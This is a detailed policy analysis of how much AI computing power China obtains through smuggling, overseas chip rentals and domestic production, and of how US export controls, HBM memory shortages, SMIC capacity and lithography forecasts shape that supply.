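In the largest known smuggling case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-based servers to a front company outside China. Prosecutors allege that brokers then moved most of the servers into China. Selling such chips is legal inside China, so dealers there can advertise them. In 2024 the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have some.

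Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI made two estimates of the total quantity smuggled, one using evidence from each end of that route.

On the supply side, Epoch built a database of alleged chip diversions in 2024 and 2025. The cases total about 282,000 H100e, and two of them, involving Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of that. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may not have gone to China, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations in the database.

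Epoch then reduced the total to allow for false reports and chips that never reached China, and increased it by much more to allow for undetected smuggling. Its central guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all diversion. After both adjustments, its estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

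To estimate smuggling from the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. It assumed between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each typically selling about 200 to 12,000 chips per year. It raised the upper limit for the months in 2025 when Washington was blocking the H20, because the *Financial Times* had found one dealer with nearly $400 million in sales. It also included an allowance for companies that smuggle chips for their own use without a dealer. The resulting estimate was 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

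Epoch combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion evidence, and got a median of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is probably too narrow, because Epoch averaged the two estimates across thousands of random simulations, which tends to cancel out extreme values. That would be reasonable if their errors were independent, but the estimates share some cases and much of the same journalism. The result depends most on the assumed detection rate, and Epoch acknowledges that the evidence is not enough to tell whether that rate is 10% or 80%.

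The trend up to 2025 is clearer than the total. Epoch's central estimates show smuggled computing power tripling, from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, while the number of chips rose by only two-thirds. Smugglers had switched to Blackwells, which have more computing power per chip.

Trade records show very little of the chip smuggling. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found $13.4 million of restricted Nvidia chips moving through Southeast Asia and India between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. That is about 0.5% of the sum in the Supermicro case alone.

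It is unclear whether smuggling kept growing in 2026. Investigators broke up several large operations, and Nvidia more than halved its list of authorized buyers in Asia. Prices in China suggest that chips are scarce there. A rack of B300s that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China, more than four times as much. Epoch's earlier cases suggested resale prices of 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. A bigger markup means that fewer chips are getting through relative to demand, but it also gives smugglers more reason to try.

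Chinese law does not forbid the trade, so the United States has to stop the chips before they reach China. The new license requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries is meant to do this. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports.

### Renting chips abroad

Renting is simpler than smuggling because no chip has to enter China. Alibaba and ByteDance began moving more of their training to Southeast Asia after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, according to Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. DeepSeek was an exception because it had built a large stock of Nvidia chips before the controls tightened.

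Rental deals can be very large. Tencent has arranged to lease 100,000 processors from the American company Oracle in Southeast Asia. Grunewald cited a report that another Oracle cluster there, for ByteDance, might reach the equivalent of 250,000 B300s by the summer of 2026. That would be more than three-quarters of the computing power he expected all of China to acquire that year, in a forecast that left out rentals.

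Nobody knows how much US computing power China rents through the cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure is all the cloud computing left over after American laboratories have rented theirs, so it is more an upper limit than a likely amount. According to the analysis, a figure near the bottom of the range is most plausible if press reports are accurate.

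In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's computing power, down from more than a third in its April estimate. The share fell because ChinaTalk built a new model of China's total, so the drop does not mean that companies are renting less. The new estimate for rented chips is about 1.2 million H100e, which implies a total of around 6 million, more than double the April total.

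ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide a third of the computing power China uses to train its most advanced models, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. A study by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, offers some evidence of this dependence. It found numerical patterns in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories that suggest the models were trained on Blackwell chips. The laboratories could only have obtained these chips by renting or smuggling them.

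For years BIS advised that selling computing time was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. The November 2026 rule changes that by requiring a license for foreign data centers once they give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that this equals 758 H100s or 334 B200s. The threshold is low enough to cover any serious training cluster. The Chinese developer Moonshot, for instance, has discussed renting 8,000 or more Blackwells in Europe, at least 20 times the limit.

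A data center that will not identify its customers counts as a suspected violator. BIS also maintains that a 2023 rule already required a license when a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's capacity. Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners to reserve at least 51% of their services for non-Chinese customers, which would keep Chinese customers' share just under that threshold.

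The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips there, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this. It also exempts systems that only recommend products or posts, which ByteDance and Alibaba run on a huge scale. BIS will judge applications case by case and has not published the factors it will weigh.

It may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had lobbied Congress for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate cloud services. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) reports that the House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate version has sponsors from both parties, but the bill had not become law by mid-November. It will lapse when this Congress ends in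 early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

Chinese developers are nonetheless taking the rule seriously. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot who says the time between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Zhipu's next flagship model, due in November, may be delayed until 2027 or later. ChinaTalk thinks the rule could add about six months to the American lead, but only if the Commerce Department enforces it. Commerce had long held back from issuing such a rule, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one and directed its release.

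Beijing threatened countermeasures. Shares in SMIC rose by as much as 9% the next day, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Investors were betting that Chinese companies cut off from rented Nvidia chips would buy domestic ones instead.

### The Institute for Progress forecast

In October 2026, a month before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published the most detailed projection covering all three channels. The Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the institute expected the computing power available to China to grow from 4.6 million H100e in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. Rented computing power would grow fastest, from 1 million to 2.8 million H100e, and account for more than 40% of the increase. Chips designed by American companies would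 provide about 65% of the 2027 total.

That 65% comes to about 5.7 million H100e. Rented chips would supply 2.8 million if all of them are American designs. Smuggled chips would supply about 0.6 million, based on the institute's estimate of a 7% share, as reported by The Business Times. Legal imports would have to supply the remaining 2.3 million or so, about five times what China had bought legally by Zakaria's April count. Importing that many would require Beijing to allow H200 imports and Nvidia to keep shipping the chip, and by mid-November neither was happening. The smuggling estimate looks cautious by comparison, because it is slightly below what Epoch thinks smugglers had already brought into China by the end of 2025.

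Suppose the institute is right about everything else, but the November rule ends all renting and nothing replaces it:

| | 2026 | 2027, as forecast | 2027, without renting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total available to China (million H100e) | 4.6 | 8.8 | 6.0 |
| Of which rented (million H100e) | 1.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Share designed in the US | – | 65% | 49% |

China would have a third less computing power than the institute forecast, which would put it further behind the United States. It would also rely less on American designs, because it had lost access to many of them.

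### A ceiling of 10%

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, has proposed going beyond rules on particular chips and limiting China's total computing power to 10% of US capacity. This would mean keeping the stock ratio at 10 or higher.

Whether China already exceeds the ceiling depends on which chips the United States counts. The American stock was probably about 30 million H100e in September 2026, which would put the ceiling at 3 million. China's official total of 2.6 million is below that, but the Institute for Progress's figure of 4.6 million, which includes chips rented abroad, is well above it.

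Unlike a compute agreement, Moolenaar's ceiling would bind only China and offer it nothing in return. The United States could keep building as fast as it liked, and China's ceiling would rise too, staying at 10% of the American total. Washington could enforce the limit only by withholding foreign chips and equipment, so the limit would last only until Chinese factories could supply that 10% themselves.

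### What Washington can still cut off

Export controls cannot remove chips that are already in China. The H20s that Nvidia sold before April 2025 and the smuggled Blackwells remain part of China's computing power. Washington can block further exports, so that the existing chips meet a shrinking share of a competitive laboratory's needs, but that takes years. The H200s in Hong Kong have left the United States but have not entered the mainland. By letting them across the border, Beijing could add 600,000 H100e to the mainland's stock, almost a quarter of the official total.

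Washington can cut off rented chips much more easily than chips already in China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the November rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them to serve Chinese customers. Some operators that already serve such customers need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. By the Institute for Progress's figures, rented chips were about 22% of the computing power available to China in 2026 and would have been 32% in 2027. Washington could remove that share within months if foreign data centers comply. Analysts quoted by Lin expect Huawei's systems, which American licensing officers could not control in this way, to fill some of the gap by 2027.

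## Chinese chip production and the shortage of memory

If Washington cuts Chinese developers off from rented chips, their main alternative is chips made in China. Chinese factories cannot yet replace much of the lost supply, because China lacks enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to finish all the chips it could otherwise make. Using a model published in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output for the year at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

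### The scarcest input

A factory can finish an AI chip only when it has every part, so a surplus of one part does nothing about a shortage of another. A designer's yearly output follows from two formulas:

chips = smallest of (good logic dies ÷ dies per chip, usable memory ÷ memory per chip, packaging capacity)

computing power = chips × H100-equivalents (H100e) per chip

Huawei's Ascend 950DT, for example, has two logic dies and four stacks of HBM. With 2 million good dies and 960,000 stacks, Huawei could make 240,000 chips, with about 1.5 million dies left over. Only more HBM would then allow it to make more chips, until it ran out of dies or packaging capacity.

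### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch calculated this by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support. Huawei expects to ship the same number, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. The last column of the table splits Epoch's total of 880,000 H100e between the chips, counting each 950 as half an H100 and each 910C as about 0.8.

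| Chip | Units | Source of memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Ordinary memory, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

Half of these chips probably contain no HBM. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own design, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory used in phones. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. The lower speed is tolerable for prefill, which does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches. Generating the answer depends more on memory bandwidth,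 so Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT.

Foreign memory still goes into chips that provide 43% of Huawei's computing power for the year. Chinese-made HBM accounts for about a seventh.

By the same model, Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips with a combined computing power of 23 million H100e. That is four times as many chips as Huawei, each with more than six times the computing power on average, so Nvidia's total is about 26 times Huawei's. This comparison leaves out other American designers. The Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter alone had more than twice the computing power of Huawei's output for the whole year.

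Huawei's sales offer a rough check on Epoch's model. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise at least 60% in 2026, from $7.5 billion. In Epoch's model, the number of chips nearly doubles, but their combined computing power rises only by about half, because a 950 is weaker than the 910C it replaces. The expected revenue growth is close to that increase in computing power, although prices have also risen.

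### Why the foreign stockpile runs out

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before the American controls on memory took full effect at the end of 2024. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them. Samsung sent 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and the compliance deadline.

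Each stack holds 16 gigabytes (GB). Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or about 166 million GB, and then subtracts what Huawei has used. The chips Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 contain about 97 million GB, but making them would have taken about 122 million GB because one package in five fails during assembly. With the same losses, the remaining 45 million GB is enough for 280,000 of the 910C chips, which need 128 GB each. Some of the 2025 chips used smuggled memory, which left enough in the stockpile for another 150,000. These add up to the 430,000 in the table and use up the rest of the stockpile.

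The smuggled quantities are the weakest numbers in the model. Epoch inferred them from unexplained jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of supplying China. The trade has continued in some form. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes brokers moving memory through Hong Kong and inside decoy processors. It also reports that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM, which suggests that the company does not have a comfortable stockpile.

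### Output on Chinese-made HBM alone

For 2027 and 2028, Epoch AI calculates what Huawei could make if all its HBM came from Chinese factories. The calculation starts with wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the number of wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

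Other Chinese chip designers also want CXMT's HBM, so Epoch lowers Huawei's assumed share from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. It assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that Huawei gets all of XMC's output. It also assumes that a memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, so chips finished in July use wafers started in February, when CXMT had less capacity. Accounting for this delay and treating SemiAnalysis's figures as year-end rates together reduce the 2026 estimate by three quarters.

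The result is about 1 million H100e from Huawei in 2028, roughly 1% of the nearly 100 million that Epoch expects from Nvidia that year. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much computing power as Huawei.

Huawei's output from Chinese-made HBM grows about eightfold in two years, from only about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to the 1 million in 2028. The 880,000 for 2026 is not comparable with the 2028 figure because it also includes chips made with smuggled memory and chips like the 950PR that need no HBM. Nvidia's output grows about fourfold, so its lead over Huawei's output from Chinese-made HBM halves, from nearly 200 times to about 100.

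Epoch AI splits that gap into the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power it gets from each gigabyte:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per GB | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power (product of the two) | about 197 times | about 99 times |

China's memory makers shrink the first gap by a factor of 6.6, which alone would cut Nvidia's lead to about 30 times. But Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte more than triples over the same two years, which cancels half of that gain.

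The 9 reflects the specifications of the two companies' planned chips. Epoch expects most of Nvidia's 2028 output to be the Rubin Ultra, which would perform 38 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and have 256 GB of memory. Huawei's Ascend 960 would perform about 4 quadrillion and, according to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), have 288 GB. The Rubin Ultra would thus do nearly 11 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte as the Ascend 960, somewhat more than the average for everything Nvidia ships that year.

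This calculation depends on the Rubin Ultra's memory, which is uncertain. Early reports gave the chip a terabyte, while more recent ones mention versions cut to as little as 192 GB because Nvidia is also short of memory. At a terabyte per chip, Nvidia could make only about a quarter as many chips from the same HBM, and its lead over Huawei would shrink toward 25 times. Nvidia has little reason to choose that design while memory limits its sales.

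### Bandwidth instead of arithmetic

The gap is smaller when output is measured by memory bandwidth, or how fast chips can move data. In 2026, Huawei's chips have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's, so Nvidia's 71-fold lead in total bandwidth is about the same as its lead in HBM. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 2.9 times as much bandwidth per gigabyte as Huawei and 32 times as much in total. Huawei's total would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's to 3.2%.

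Bandwidth is often the better measure for developers who mainly want to run models. China's position in 2028 is about three times better on this measure than on the one that gives 1%, but still very weak.

Neither measure reflects how well chips work together. Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting many of them, and its new SuperPoD system links 8,192, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. Epoch considers this the area where Huawei competes best. However, any chip in Nvidia's rack can reach any other at full speed, while data crossing a SuperPoD may have to pass through congested links. Huawei's software is also a handicap. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site.

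### An optimistic case for 2030

Epoch AI also made a rough calculation for 2030, deliberately generous to China. It assumed that Chinese factories will be starting 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year, well above the 1.4 million in some industry estimates, and that 30% of them will be for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also assumed that all of Huawei's chips will be Ascend 980s, which have 384 GB of memory and eight times the 4-bit speed of the 950.

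Under those assumptions, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. This is 12% to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, so Nvidia would still make about seven times as much as Huawei even if its output did not grow after 2028. With 1.4 million wafers a month instead of 2 million, Huawei would make about 8 to 13 million H100e.

The estimate depends as much on the assumed performance of the chip as on the number of wafers. Huawei has published no specifications for the 980, so Epoch extended the trend of speed doubling with each generation. At about 4 H100e per chip, the range implies 3 to 4.5 million chips. SMIC's next process fits only about 20% more transistors per square millimeter, so most of the improvement would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, both of which increase the number of failures.

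### Whether CXMT is on schedule

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that Epoch was too optimistic about Chinese HBM that year. Its estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese memory requires nearly a million working stacks, but *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume.

CXMT was only about to begin limited production of HBM3E, the generation that brings in most of the industry's revenue, according to Reuters reporting carried in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests its HBM3E performed more like the previous generation. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that mass production could follow in 2027.

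If none of those 240,000 chips appear in 2026, Huawei's total falls by only 14%, to about 760,000 H100e. A delay would reduce the 2028 projection more, because that projection depends entirely on Chinese HBM. However, if CXMT raised its yields from 25% to SK Hynix's 70%, it would get nearly three times as much usable memory from the same number of wafers. Epoch's model already assumes some improvement in yields.

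Rising chip prices are another sign of a memory shortage. The Standard reported that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% as memory costs climbed. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of those chips at one site in Inner Mongolia, half of the 950DTs in Epoch's estimate for 2026.

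Huawei is also designing its own HBM. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* describes a version that bonds five whole wafers into a stack instead of connecting layers through holes in the silicon. A defect in any layer can spoil the finished stack, so if 90% of the dies on each wafer were good, only 59% of five-layer stacks would be. Huawei also still needs memory wafers for this design, and it has not named its supplier.

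### Whether SMIC can make enough logic dies

In Epoch's model, memory is scarcer than logic through 2028. If logic dies or packaging ran short first, its figures would be upper limits.

SMIC's yields are poor, and they get worse quickly as dies get larger, because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the relation is:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

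In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of the 137 mm² dies for one of Huawei's phone chips worked, the same defect density would leave 12% of 800 mm² dies working. The formula also shows why Huawei made the 950 smaller than the 910C. Both chips have two dies, but each die is about 665 mm² in the 910C and about 400 mm² in the 950, so yield would rise from 18% to 35%. A wafer also holds more of the smaller dies. Huawei therefore gets about twice as much computing power from each wafer, even though each die does less arithmetic.

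At a 35% yield, a wafer provides about 50 good dies, enough for 25 chips. Allowing for packages that fail, Huawei needs roughly 4,500 wafers a month to make all the 950s in Epoch's estimate. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometer and more advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei's 950s would use less than a tenth of SMIC's 2026 capacity.

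Other estimates of SMIC's capacity are lower. Tom's Hardware reports that the company wants to increase its 7- and 5-nanometer capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies that it started from about 20,000. The 950s would need less than a quarter of even that starting capacity. SMIC reportedly aims for half a million wafers a month by 2030.

SMIC also shows signs of a capacity shortage. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's 7nm capacity a more immediate constraint on China than the country's ability to design chips. SMIC used 97.3% of its total capacity in the third quarter, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*, but that figure covers all of its factories, most of which make less advanced chips. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic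 chip substitution accelerates*, reports that the AI-related orders that beat the company's expectations were for specialty memory, controllers and BCD chips, which manage power.

Even if memory becomes plentiful, SMIC cannot expand quickly. Some of the equipment it orders takes more than 24 months to arrive, according to 24-ore's *SMIC*, which cites Reuters. An Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from a blank wafer to a finished package, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC. Huawei is building its own factories, which Patel and colleagues think could eventually produce more than SMIC.

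### Huawei's faster roadmap

Huawei announced in September 2026 that it would launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 instead of late that year. It plans to launch the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029.

While memory is scarce, an earlier launch may do little to raise total output. A 960 with 288 GB uses as much memory as three of the 96 GB 950DTs that Epoch expects in 2026. Three 950DTs are worth 1.5 H100e, while one 960 would be worth about 1 if it doubles the 950's speed. Switching to the newer chip would therefore reduce the computing power Huawei gets from its HBM by about a third. Customers may still prefer the 960 because large models run better on fewer chips with more memory each.

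Huawei has also raised its performance targets. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of Epoch's work, give a sevenfold improvement over two generations, compared with fourfold in the detailed model. If the full difference applied to the 2028 projection, Huawei's output would rise from 1 million to 1.75 million H100e, still less than 2% of Nvidia's. The real effect would probably be smaller, because much of the improvement comes from lower-precision arithmetic, whereas H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit speed.

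Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of logic to fit more transistors into the same area. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. Nvidia will reportedly stack much denser silicon in 2028.

### Other estimates and other Chinese designers

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two companies shortly after President Trump's December 2025 decision on the H200. In his median case, Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. His aggressive case doubles both numbers. Epoch's figure of 1.5 million for 2026 is halfway between the two cases.

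Huawei's computing power as a percentage of Nvidia's falls in both of McGuire's cases. In the aggressive case it goes from 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and in the median case it drops to 1% by 2027. These percentages are close to Epoch's, although McGuire's aggressive case assumes more chips from both companies. He took his chip counts as given rather than deriving them from memory supply, so his analysis supports Epoch's estimate of the size of the gap but is not evidence that memory is the cause.

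Patel and colleagues based their 2026 forecast on memory supply a year before Epoch did, but the forecast was partly wrong. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends, which is close to Epoch's figure. They concluded that Huawei could not make even 1 million chips that year without more foreign HBM. They knew Huawei could use slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei used it in a chip designed for the part of the work where memory speed matters least, and plans to make 750,000 of them.

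A model of Huawei alone also leaves out Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu, Biren and others. Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI computing production, which would put the national total for 2026 at 1.1 million H100e. For 2028, it assumes that Huawei's competitors get 35% of CXMT's HBM. If they got as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei does, China's total from domestic HBM would be about 1.5 million H100e. On these assumptions, including the other companies would raise Chinese output by 25% to 50%, and Nvidia would still produce more than 60 times as much as China in 2028.

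### What would make Chinese output several times larger

The most important assumption is that HBM limits the number of chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that if Huawei had enough HBM for every logic die China could make, it could produce more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That would be about 4 million H100e, more than four times Epoch's estimate for the year and about a sixth of Nvidia's output.

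Those chips would need 40 million stacks of HBM, three times the stockpile that Chinese companies built up in 2024. Large legal sales from South Korea could supply that much, and during trade talks in 2025 Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM. Smuggling is a less likely source. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese factories in 2028, its output would rise to about 11 million H100e, but the smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion.

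CXMT could also convert more of its ordinary memory lines to HBM. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that HBM will take up 20% of CXMT's wafers in 2028. If CXMT had the extra equipment for stacking, converting all of its wafers would increase Huawei's output to about 5 million H100e, but China would lose its largest supply of memory for phones, computers and servers.

Huawei could also get around the limit by making more chips like the 950PR. Five million of them would add 2.5 million H100e, more than twice what Epoch projects from domestic HBM in 2028. They would need roughly 21,000 of SMIC's wafers a month, about a quarter of the capacity that Patel and colleagues expect in 2027. These chips would be poor at the memory-heavy parts of AI work. Huawei's published plans through 2029 do not include a shift toward them, but the company has already made such a shift once, on a scale that its most careful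 observers did not expect.

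## Chipmaking machines and the date of Chinese self-sufficiency

SMIC's logic dies and CXMT's memory both depend on imported lithography machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML. China could therefore end its memory shortage and still need ASML for every new advanced factory. In the most detailed public forecast, Chinese machines replace those imports in the mid-2030s. Yet some market analysts expect China to be mostly self-sufficient in AI chips by 2030, and by one count it already is. The dates differ so much because people use "self-sufficiency" to mean several things.

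### How DUV and EUV machines print circuits

Before exposing a wafer, a factory coats it with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. The DUV machines in advanced factories use a wavelength of 193 nanometers, and EUV machines use 13.5. Immersion DUV machines have a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer patterns than dry DUV machines.

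To make the densest layers of a 7-nanometer chip, SMIC splits each layer's pattern between several masks, the plates that carry the pattern, and exposes the layer repeatedly. TSMC also used DUV machines this way when it began 7-nanometer production in 2018. A layer that takes four exposures needs about four times as much machine time as a layer that takes one. Industry insiders put the yield at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. With four times the exposures and half the yield, each working chip would need eight times as much machine time for that layer.

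SMIC could use the method to make 5-nanometer chips with still more exposures, but there is little evidence that it does so in volume. The trade publication TechPowerUp claimed in December 2025 that SMIC was doing this. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) notes that by early 2026 nobody had clearly found such a chip in a teardown of Chinese products, and that people in China were attributing any real 5-nanometer output to TSMC, working through third parties. David Dai of the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with their current machines.

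More DUV machines would still let SMIC make more 7-nanometer chips. By one estimate, China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since late 2023 and now stands at 340 or more, although many of them make less advanced chips. American Affairs estimates that SMIC has enough of them to process about 70,000 wafers a month at its two most advanced factories.

### A forecast based on ASML's history

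*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project with The Substrate, is the most detailed public forecast of when China could build such machines itself. It covers two milestones, which are large-scale commercial production of 7-nanometer chips on Chinese immersion DUV machines and of 5-nanometer chips on Chinese EUV machines. A prototype that makes a few working chips would not count.

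In one of two methods based on ASML's history, the forecasters measured how long the world industry took to develop each technology and added that time to the year China started. For example, 30 years passed between Nikon's first DUV research machine in 1988 and TSMC's 7-nanometer production in 2018. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was founded in 2002, so the same pace would bring China to that milestone in 2032.

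They also judged that China's best current machine, a 2025 prototype from the Huawei-linked company Yuliangsheng, was roughly where ASML had been in 2007. ASML needed another eight years to sell a machine capable of 7-nanometer work, and TSMC started making 7-nanometer chips commercially three years after that. At the same pace, China would have such a machine in 2033 and would make 7-nanometer chips commercially with its own machines in 2036.

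| Milestone | Method | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm with Chinese DUV | Industry history | 2002 + 30 years; 2011 + 27 years | 2032–2038 |
| 7 nm with Chinese DUV | Matching machines | 2025 + 8 years; 2025 + 11 years | 2033–2036 |
| 5 nm with Chinese EUV | Industry history | 2015 + 23 years; 2021 + 23 years | 2038–2044 |
| 5 nm with Chinese EUV | Matching machines | 2025 + 12 years; 2025 + 14 years | 2037–2039 |

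AI Futures Project treats the midpoint of each range as its median but attaches no probabilities to the ends, so readers cannot work out from the table how likely China is to succeed by 2030. The forecasters offer the dates as a starting point and do not combine them with other evidence into a final estimate.

All four ranges are based on the experience of essentially one company. ASML's 30 years include the time its customers spent working through each earlier generation of chip, and in 1995 they had no need for a 7-nanometer machine. A follower that knows what it wants to build can skip some of that. Chinese engineers already know, for instance, that ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before turning to tin. They can also hire former ASML staff, take apart imported machines and draw on a state fund with $48 billion to invest. Better AI systems may help with simulation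 and software, though engineers will still have to run physical tests.

Other differences could slow China down. ASML worked with suppliers that already led the world, such as Zeiss in optics, and with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, which invested in ASML to sustain EUV development. China's suppliers mostly grew out of university research. Domestic machines need to be used in production to mature, but Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to use them because ASML's machines give better yields. Chinese firms have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist that DUV machines use, so a Chinese machine could still depend on Japanese chemicals.

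### Evidence of faster progress

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV ones. His EUV forecast may be compatible with commercial use in the late 2030s, since ASML's machines could be called pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019, when chipmakers began commercial production with them. His DUV forecast is earlier than that of AI Futures Project, whose earliest date is 2032.

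News from July 2026 gives his view some support. The state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had begun making immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. The company had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The first five machines are for 28-nanometer production and are being tested in factories, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

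This news moves the AI Futures Project dates by only about a year. The group expected Yuliangsheng's 2027 machine to resemble one that ASML shipped in 2009. If Aishengna reached that standard in 2026 and then progressed at ASML's pace, it would have a 7-nanometer machine in 2032, and commercial production would follow in 2035. Even those dates may be too early, since a source told Reuters that Aishengna's machine was still far from matching ASML's. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gives 2038 as the date by which China should complete a viable 7-nanometer machine. Twenty-five machines by the end of 2027 would also be few compared with the 340 or more already in Chinese factories.

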